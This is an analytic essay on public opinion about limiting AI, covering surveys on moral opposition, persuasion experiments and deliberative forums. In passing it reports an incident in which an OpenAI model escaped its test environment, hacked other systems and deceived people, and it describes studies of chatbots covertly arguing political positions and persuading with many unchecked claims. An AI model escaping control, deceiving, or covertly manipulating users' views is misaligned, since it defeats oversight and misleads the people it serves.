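In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked representative samples of Americans the same kind of question about several uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said that a use they opposed would be wrong everywhere, whatever its consequences and however much it occurred. If "most" holds for each use, these absolute opponents made up between 22% and 44% of the sample for the least popular use and between 3% and 6% for the most popular. Even 44% is slightly below the 46% that Scott's team found for genetic engineering.

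People who objected to one use on moral grounds tended to object to the others too. Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, argues in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) that practical worries can't explain resistance to such different uses. But such worries might explain some of it, since someone who distrusts AI companies or thinks AI makes too many mistakes has a practical reason to object to both medical advice and self-driving cars.

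There is better evidence that these attitudes last. The researchers brought participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have helped them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition in the original survey used AI 42% less. Few survey answers about AI have predicted what people did more than a year and a half later. However, people who refuse to use AI may not want a law against it, and none of this evidence concerns a pause on development.

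Moral opponents mostly gave practical reasons for their position. They may have made up their minds first and looked for reasons afterwards, or they may have given the reasons they expected a stranger to accept. Their practical answers are also a problem for studies such as *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which sorted people's written explanations into cost-benefit and rule-based reasoning. A person with an absolute objection who wrote about accuracy would wrongly end up in the cost-benefit group.

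Simon Friis and James Riley tested whether objections to AI weaken when its benefits increase. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 US adults, who each rated some of 940 occupations. Given AI's current abilities, the public supported automating 30% of the occupations. This rose to 58% when the researchers described AI that outperformed people at lower cost. According to the abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, 12% of occupations stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a seven-point scale of repugnance, automating the work of clergy and childcare workers scored 5.9, compared with 2.2 for file clerks.

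These percentages show that much of the resistance to automation depends on how well AI performs, and that the rest is concentrated in work such as care, therapy and worship. They count occupations rather than people, so they don't measure how many Americans hold absolute views. Someone who would never accept an AI priest also might not object to training a more powerful model.

### AI that can feel

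People seem especially likely to object absolutely to AI with experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about such AI in May 2024. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it and 31% disagreed. The public's average answer was 0.20 on a scale from −2 to 2, close to the midpoint, but opinion was divided, since 72% took a side. The researchers were much less divided, with 17% agreeing and 59% disagreeing.

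Safeguards had far broader support. About 85% of the public agreed that developers should start implementing them now, although the statement did not specify which risks they would address or whether they would protect people or the AI. A government ban had less support than the moral rule for developers, with 31% in favor and 41% against, so some people evidently think that building such an AI would be wrong but don't want the state to forbid it. The AIMS survey found more than twice as much support for a global ban on sentient AI, which is another reason to doubt that most answers to such questions express a fixed rule.

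An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence of how firm the objection is. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. One group then read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely, a second read that it had safeguards, and a third read neither.

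| What the public read about safeguards | Oppose the project | Strongly oppose it | Support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60% | 29% | 21% |
| Nothing | 34% | 15% | 42% |
| Safeguards in place | 30% | 12% | 48% |

Safeguards halved the opposition. Many people were therefore objecting to the risk of suffering rather than to creating a mind. The 30% who remained opposed could include people with a protected value, but also people who doubted that the safeguards would work. People can also oppose a project whose model already exists without believing that nobody should have built it.

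### Real values or closed inquiry

Moral conviction can be read as the best evidence of what people want. Many people think buying and selling human organs is wrong even if a market would leave people better off, and they would not regard a list of benefits as an answer to their objection. Someone who thinks humanity has no right to create its own successor objects to superintelligence in a similar way. If they understand what they are giving up and still refuse, their preference is as considered as one based on calculation. It may also be more durable, as opposition to human cloning has been.

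On the other reading, conviction is a sign that someone has stopped inquiring. Fernbach's results suggest this, as does how readily people in surveys call things absolutely wrong. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and how people come to see things in moral terms.

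Opponents' refusal to change their minds can't show which reading is right, for the same reason that it couldn't show whether Brandt's compulsive eater was rational. It would help to ask them what benefits a ban might prevent or delay, what the best argument against it is, and whether they still want one. A person who can name a delayed medical treatment, explain why someone might accept the risk to get it, and still support a ban has considered the matter. Baron and Leshner came closest to this when they made students think of exceptions to their own rules. Most of the rules survived, which is some evidence for the first reading, but the researchers studied 50 students and did not ask about AI.

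Absolute conviction probably accounts for a minority of the support for limits on AI. Only 21% chose the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban over mandatory standards, and someone who would never accept more powerful AI should have chosen the ban. The 30% who told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI may also hold such a conviction, but they were not asked whether any benefit would change their minds. The prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would not fully satisfy any of them who hold a protected value, because it could end.

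## What information and argument do to support for limits

People who answer a poll question differently after reading an argument about AI may do so because they learned something, for instance that a pause would leave existing chatbots running. If so, the direction of the change should depend on the content of the argument, and the people who knew least should change their answers most.

A message can also activate an attitude that people already hold. A shopper who vaguely dislikes gene technology may not think about it while choosing a yogurt, but a leaflet on the subject, even a favorable one, brings that dislike to mind. Activation is the more likely explanation when messages with opposite content shift answers in the same direction.

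People may also trust an argument less simply because they see that someone disputes it, without working out whether the counterargument is any good. This isn't foolish, but it means that a weak counterargument could reduce their trust as much as a strong one.

### Arguments about extinction, with and without a reply

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again. The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

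In the first poll, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. People often lowered their estimates even when they called the argument fairly compelling. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

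That rise is barely distinguishable from noise. If the arguments had no effect, a gap of about 100 people to 75 would still occur 6 or 7% of the time. The drop in the first poll is harder to attribute to chance, but it is based on 40 answers. The researchers also compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning who saw a counterargument.

The answer format also made a big difference. Some people typed a number, some dragged a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their estimates much more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they read anything. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

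One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, even though it was among the worst at raising estimates. Ratings of how convincing an argument is are evidently a poor guide to whether it persuades people.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A comment on the post suggests this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the substantial chance that experts put on extinction. Someone who had just estimated 24% had good reason to lower that figure, so people may have learned from the argument even though it appeared to fail.

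People can lower their estimate of the risk and still support limits. In YouGov's 2023 polling on a six-month pause, support was about the same whether or not the question included a short statement of opposition. This suggests that the mere presence of a counterargument doesn't have a large effect on support for a pause.

### Which arguments move people toward limits

An hour of argument changed people's views more than a paragraph did. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.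 Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which is consistent with learning. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the 10 self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. However, there was no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

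Newcomers and experts gave similar risk estimates before the talk, but the newcomers' estimates tended to be higher afterwards. If people who have followed the debate for years are no more worried than people who haven't, some of the newcomers' extra worry may fade as they hear more of the debate.

Campaigners have run larger tests of which harms make people act. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized trial by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, though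 the petitions differed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommend talking about harms that affect people personally, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI and so has a practical interest in finding the most effective message.

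Concern about one kind of harm does not seem to reduce concern about others. According to the forum post, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments on 10,800 people in the US and UK that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.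 Engagious says the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

This looks like learning, since people responded to an event they hadn't known about. But the company changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react. In July, participants had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaign might lose little support for those policies even if it failed to persuade people about extinction.

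None of these studies shows whether support for a pause survives a good case against it. Most of them tested which message would move people furthest toward concern or action, and hearing only such messages does little to test people's preferences.

### The argument about China

Opponents of limits often argue that China would overtake any country that slowed down. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of US voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI as a result. This suggests that most voters would not abandon regulation just because someone mentions China. The poll can't show how many voters the argument moved, because that would require randomly choosing which respondents hear it.

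*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes an experiment published in 2019 that randomly assigned Americans to different arguments about an AI arms race between the two countries. GovAI concluded that warning people about such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. The experiment was not about a pause, and it predates the chatbots that made AI familiar to most people.

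The argument about China may have more effect on which limits people want than on whether they want any. In the focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the US regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A poll that offered only national rules could count them as opponents of regulation.

### How far one conversation can move a view

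A conversation is a harder test of an opinion than a survey question, because the other person or AI can answer objections as they come up. AI now lets researchers run thousands of such conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with the model GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with one of ten policy stances from 0 to 100. Some then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for the stance, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the non-political chat, persuaders from the general public raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite competitive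 debaters who had chosen and prepared for the issues raised it by 8.3, and AI raised it by about 14. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with the persuading AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans.

Policy views can move that far in a quarter of an hour, but few people have such conversations in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open persuasion with hidden persuasion. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had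 one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

The open conversation changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, a difference that could have been chance. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open one.

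The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings to raise basic income encountered the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

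Support for a limit on AI can hold steady in polls for months while people hear occasional remarks against it, but this is weak evidence that the support would survive the full case against the limit. Most supporters of a pause may never have spent 15 minutes with someone who argued well against one.

### What a 21-point shift says about the original view

If a conversation changes support by 21 points, at least about a fifth of the people must have answered differently than they would have without it. A public with firm, well-considered views on basic income would not move that much after one conversation, so it is fair to conclude that many of the original answers were not settled.

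The size of the shift partly reflects the researchers' decision to count neutral answers as opposition, so someone who went from mild support to neutral had changed sides. On the original five-point scale, answers moved by about half a point on average. The researchers had also chosen basic income because few Americans were likely to have firm opinions on it. A pause on AI is similar in that few voters name AI as a priority, but neither experiment shows that views on a pause would move as far.

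Changing one's mind also doesn't show that one had no real opinion before. A person with a carefully considered view should revise it on learning an important fact, and the people who changed their minds may have heard a good argument for the first time.

Most of the change disappears with time. Velez and colleagues measured their 21-point change right after the conversation and did not measure it again later. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect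 had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could have been chance.

So the original views were more durable than the immediate shifts suggest. Zaller and Feldman's theory may explain this. During the conversation, people have mostly one side's considerations in mind and answer from those. Months later they answer from their usual mix of considerations, which may include only one or two of the arguments they heard. This durability doesn't make the original view considered, because people may have returned to it simply by forgetting the case against it.

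A conversation can also leave a person on the same side but less sure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. If views on AI policy respond the same way, a campaign against limits could make supporters of limits less sure well before polls showed fewer people supporting them.

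A change of opinion does not reliably predict a change in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated.

### Lessons and leaflets about gene technology

Research on GM food offers an example of activation and an example of learning. In *The Biotechnology Communication Paradox* (2003), Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer gave about 1,650 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK balanced general information about genetic modification, details about a particular product, or ordinary advertising. All three made people less inclined to choose GM products, and none improved attitudes to GM food. People who saw only a labeled product did not react this way.

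If the consumers had been learning, an advertisement and a balanced briefing should have affected them differently. Scholderer and Frewer concluded that the material had instead activated negative attitudes the consumers already held. The consumers may also have reacted to being given an explanation at all, since companies don't usually explain why a food such as yogurt is acceptable.

Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues got the opposite result in *Modifying Attitudes About Modified Foods* (2019). They found that people who knew more about genetic modification viewed it more favorably, and that this knowledge predicted attitudes better than general knowledge of science did. They then taught American students the basic science over five weeks. The students became more positive about GM food, were more willing to eat it and saw it as less risky.

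The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Europeans around 2000 had lived through years of public controversy over GM food, so they had stronger existing attitudes to activate than American students did. A leaflet also takes only minutes to read, while five weeks of lessons give people time to understand how something works. The students may also have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

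So far, reactions to arguments about AI look more like learning than activation. The optimistic and pessimistic speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested moved demand for government intervention in opposite directions, whereas activation should have moved it in the same direction. But those interviews took place in 2024, and Americans' views of AI have since become more negative. If their attitudes harden as Europeans' did toward GM food, a company that advertises the benefits of AI could increase support for limits.

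### When a change is an improvement

People's opinions don't always improve when they receive information, as the basic income experiment shows. The chatbot argued against basic income to supporters and for it to opponents, and both groups moved toward the position it argued. They can't both have moved closer to the view a well-informed person would hold. Each group heard mainly one side, chosen because the group disagreed with it.

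More facts don't guarantee better judgment, partly because people can't easily tell which claims are facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were wrong, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Someone who changes their mind after hearing many claims may therefore be worse informed than before.

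Accurate information can also mislead if one side selects it. One briefing on a pause could list the medical treatments it might delay, and another could list the incidents in which AI systems have escaped control. Both could be entirely true, but they would probably push readers in opposite directions. Lessons on how genetic modification works are relevant to whether the food is safe to eat, but not to objections about the power of seed companies. Similarly, an explanation of how chatbots work does not settle whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

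A change of opinion is better evidence of a considered preference if both sides approved the briefing, the briefing answered the objections people actually have, and people knew more afterwards. It is also better evidence if people could question what they were told, which someone reading a briefing alone can't do.

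## What happens to opinion when people deliberate

In a deliberation, people meet in person or by video call with others who disagree and with experts who take questions. Since 2022, researchers and companies have organized deliberations on AI in about a dozen countries. Participants mostly became more favorable to AI. In the forum with the most detailed results, they also became more opposed to leaving it without rules.

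### How a deliberative poll works

A Norwegian experiment is a good guide to deliberative polling because it had an unusually strong control group. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. They ran the poll in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. They asked people whether public authorities should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

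Organizers begin with a random sample so that participants resemble the public. The Norwegian team drew 24,001 names from the national population register and recruited 207, fewer than one in 100. The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), compares participants with those who didn't take part. The two groups were similar in sex, income and country of birth. But 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last election, compared with 69%. Weighting the answers by age, sex and county barely changed the results, though this did not correct for education or voting.

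Participants then answer a first survey and receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee usually vets the briefing. The vetting matters because many participants will never read anything else on the subject.

Next, the organizers randomly assign people to small groups, so that most will meet someone who disagrees with them. Without this mixing, discussion can make people more extreme. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs in separate groups. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

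A moderator also keeps confident speakers from taking over. The Norwegian groups met online, on a Stanford University platform with an automated moderator. The platform queues speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, steps in if someone is uncivil, and moves the group through the agenda.

Each group ends its discussion by writing questions for a panel of experts. In Norway, every group chose two by majority vote, and a researcher put the most popular ones to the experts. The groups then repeated the cycle with new points to discuss. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* reports that the event lasted five hours.

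Finally, participants answer the first survey's questions again. They do this individually, so nobody has to agree with the group or defend an answer in front of it.

A control group shows how participants' views would have changed anyway. Its members usually only answer both surveys, so participants may have changed their answers simply because they spent a pleasant day with thoughtful strangers. The Norwegian team therefore had its control group deliberate too, but about carbon capture and storage. Any extra change in the AI group's views on AI must have come from what its members read and heard about AI.

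### Why support for AI rose in Norway

The table gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point.

| Decision in which authorities would use AI | Discussed AI: before | Discussed AI: after | Discussed carbon capture: before | Discussed carbon capture: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to settle refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
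| Whom to invite to a sick-leave meeting | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Whom to parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support for each use of AI rose by almost a point among the 118 people who discussed AI, and hardly changed among the 89 who discussed carbon capture. Average opinion on using AI in parole went from mild opposition to mild support.

One likely reason is that participants learned how officials make these decisions now. Case managers in Norway choose by hand where refugees will live and who should attend a sick-leave meeting. People who have never thought about this may compare AI with an ideal official, and may like AI better after hearing about the real procedure. Participants said they knew more afterwards about how the authorities settle refugees and run sick-leave meetings. But they rated their own knowledge and did not take a test, so this explanation is only plausible. Even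 after deliberating, the average participant claimed slightly less than "somewhat good" knowledge of AI.

The result is strong evidence about the three uses but weak evidence about AI in general, because in each case a public authority would use AI for one narrow task in a country where trust in government is high. A person could favor all three uses and still want companies to stop training more powerful models.

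### More favorable to AI, and more in favor of rules

Meta has organized three forums on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, covering chatbots in 2023, AI agents in 2024, and AI glasses and other wearables in 2025. The lab's *Meta Community Forum on AI Wearables* (2026) compares all three. In each of the ten national samples, the share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey.

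Among Americans, the share who saw a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum and from 38% to 47% during the 2025 forum. Even after deliberating, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been at the start. The two forums involved different people discussing different products, but two years of living with AI seem to have lowered opinion of it by more than either forum raised it.

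Among the 319 Americans in the 2025 forum, people who felt better about AI did not want fewer limits on it.

| Proposal about AI glasses | Support: before | Support: after | Oppose: before | Oppose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules on their use in public | 36% | 24% | 48% | 65% |
| No rules on their use at work or school | 27% | 17% | 57% | 73% |
| No rules on their use in private | 47% | 45% | 36% | 41% |
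| Governments decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% | 49% | 46% |
| People decide for themselves in public, following social norms | 59% | 68% | 19% | 18% |
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to record | 18% | 16% | 55% | 73% |

Opposition to having no rules grew most for use in public and at work or school, where other people would be affected, and changed little for private use. Participants talked about strangers who might not want a camera on them and students who might cheat. These arguments seem to have changed their views, because if participants had simply come to dislike the product, opposition would have grown for private use too.

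Participants did not conclude that the state should write the rules. Support for letting governments decide about public use rose by 7 points, but the share with no opinion fell by the same amount and the average rating hardly changed. Some of the new supporters probably had no opinion before deliberating. At least 32% of participants both opposed having no rules and wanted people to decide for themselves, presumably because they counted social norms as rules.

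The share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before the deliberation. People in this kind of deliberation learn the vocabulary of a debate faster than they learn how the technology works. What they learn may be enough for deciding whether glasses should record strangers, but it is less clearly enough for judging whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

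The forum had a control group that answered both surveys, but the lab's report compares the two groups only at the start. Some of the changes in the table could therefore have come from news events or from answering the same questions twice. Among participants, 87% called the event valuable, though 20% said the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

An average can also hide groups that moved in opposite directions. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is unclear how much the gains in optimism differ between kinds of people. In the wearables forum, average ratings did not differ reliably by sex or age.

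### Who chooses the questions

Participants in the wearables forum could not vote to keep AI glasses off the market, because every proposal concerned how people should use them or who should decide. The same was true of a larger forum on AI agents in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the forum's two guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, both of which presuppose that companies will build agents.

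The forum on AI agents brought together 503 people from the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the forum's corporate partners. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants liked agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before acting.

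The answers to these questions are useful to a company deciding how to design an agent, but citing them as the informed public's view of AI development would be misleading. A careful briefing and a neutral moderator can make a discussion fair only to the options on its agenda.

Companies have also commissioned much of this work. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* reviews projects for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 program that paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. She complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the program never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach could support. She also notes that Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model in 2023, and that the resulting model was less biased in some areas. A small internal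 team, advised by outside experts, wrote the new set of principles that Anthropic published in January 2026. So a company that sponsors a deliberation chooses the question and can also choose whether to act on the answer.

A deliberation on legislation comes closer to the limits that pollsters ask about. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the lab brought together 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's Consumer AI Act. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans served as controls. The act sets legal duties for companies that develop or use algorithms to make decisions about people, and participants discussed such decisions in work, healthcare and housing. The act does not cover generative AI such as chatbots, so views on it are weak evidence of what people think about a pause on more powerful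 models.

The small sample is also a problem. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if they were chosen at random, so a group this size could reveal only a large difference between Coloradans and other Americans.

### When citizens write the proposals

Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet for longer than participants in a deliberative poll. They write recommendations together and vote on them, rather than answering a fixed list of questions. The resulting document doesn't show how many members changed their minds.

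EPFL, a polytechnic in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 members from the volunteers, adjusting the odds of selection so that the group would resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and politics.

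Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 70% wanted public authorities to control AI development strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. If people with those worries wanted a halt, an assembly free to write its own proposals had a good opportunity to propose one.

The members listened to experts and two members of parliament, sorted their concerns into eight groups, narrowed these to five, and wrote 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. The members wrote in a preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and that AI systems should have limited power to make decisions on their own. They did not propose a pause or a ban,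 and two of their proposals would increase support for AI research.

This is some evidence that people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want to stop it, even after four days of discussion. But the members were advising Switzerland, which has little influence over how fast American and Chinese companies develop AI, so they may have thought a Swiss pause would be pointless. The speakers covered topics including how AI works, data security and Swiss sovereignty. If members never heard a case for a pause, they had less reason to propose one.

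The organizer also had an interest in the outcome. The lead speaker on the first two days was a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which helped pay for the assembly. One proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL named first among the possible recipients. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them toward that proposal. But most of them had come to learn about the subject, and people can only judge a presentation's neutrality by what they already know.

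In an exit survey of 39 members, the average member reported a more favorable view of AI than before. That fits the pattern in Norway and in Meta's forums, although this case had no control group.

### The British debate on GM crops

Learning more about a technology doesn't always make people like it. In the summer of 2003, before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, the British government paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?* Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. The debate drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires, and more than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK.

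People who spend an evening discussing GM crops tend to have strong views on them. Around the time of the debate, its evaluators, including Nick Pidgeon and Wouter Poortinga, surveyed a representative sample of about 1,400 members of the public. Of these, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, so the meetings reflected the direction of public opinion, but they made the public seem far more decided than it was. Public hearings on data centers call for the same caution, because the people who attend are mostly those who object.

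The organizers had expected this and also recruited 77 ordinary people into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members looked into GM crops on their own in between. They began less hostile and much less certain than the people at the open meetings. By the second meeting, they were more willing to accept that GM technology might have some benefits, particularly for medicine and for poor countries, but their worries about its risks had grown even more. The board that ran the debate concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged with the subject.

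These groups are a fairer test than the open meetings, but they included only 77 people. The researchers also did not give members a vetted briefing for the two weeks, so members found their own material when much of the British press was hostile to GM food. There was no control group to show how much that coverage alone would have changed people's opinions.

Small panels can reach opposite verdicts on the same question. In 2003, Britain's Food Standards Agency held a citizens' jury, a smaller version of an assembly, in Slough. Most of its 15 members decided that GM food should be available to buy. Two other juries that year, organized by researchers at Newcastle University, called for a halt to its sale. The juries heard different witnesses, and chance alone could produce such a disagreement between groups of that size.

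The contrast with Norway is still informative. Norwegians discussed three specific uses of AI, each with an obvious purpose. The British groups discussed whether to allow a whole technology, and most shoppers saw no benefit to themselves from it. A deliberation on whether to pause AI would also be about a whole technology, as in Britain, but many participants would already have found AI useful, which would make it closer to the Norwegian case in that respect.

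### Juries on editing human genes

Later juries considered whether and when to allow changes to human DNA. In June 2021, an Australian citizens' jury of 23 people with no professional or activist connection to genome editing met in Canberra for four days. The jurors focused on the conditions under which editing might be acceptable and did not ask for a blanket ban.

UK law prohibits starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose genes have been edited. In September 2022, Wellcome Connecting Science, a research and education organization, asked a jury of 21 people in England whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. After four days of deliberation, 17 said yes and four said no.

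All 21 had experience of a genetic condition, either their own or a relative's. That makes them a poor sample of the public, and more likely to see the drawbacks of a ban. But they also knew better than most what it would mean to describe a disability as something to remove, and some drew on that experience to argue for caution. The vote shows that people can deliberate about a strict ban on a morally charged technology and decide to look for exceptions. Whether they would have opposed the editing beforehand is unknown, because nobody measured their views in the way a deliberative poll does.

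The comparison with superintelligence is loose, because the jurors could name the diseases that editing might prevent and the families it might help, while it is much harder to picture what people would lose from a pause on AI.

### Whether the changes last

The Norwegian experiment and the wearables forum each surveyed people before and after the event, but not months later. Participants may since have drifted back to their old opinions, as most people do after a persuasive conversation with an AI.

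Two American studies followed people for longer. In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a weekend deliberating as part of America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that a year later these voters still differed from a control group in their voting intentions and actual votes. The researchers attribute this to greater interest in politics, which is different from keeping the same opinion on each policy. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin uses another one-year follow-up, around a midterm election, to ask whether deliberation could make people more deliberative voters.

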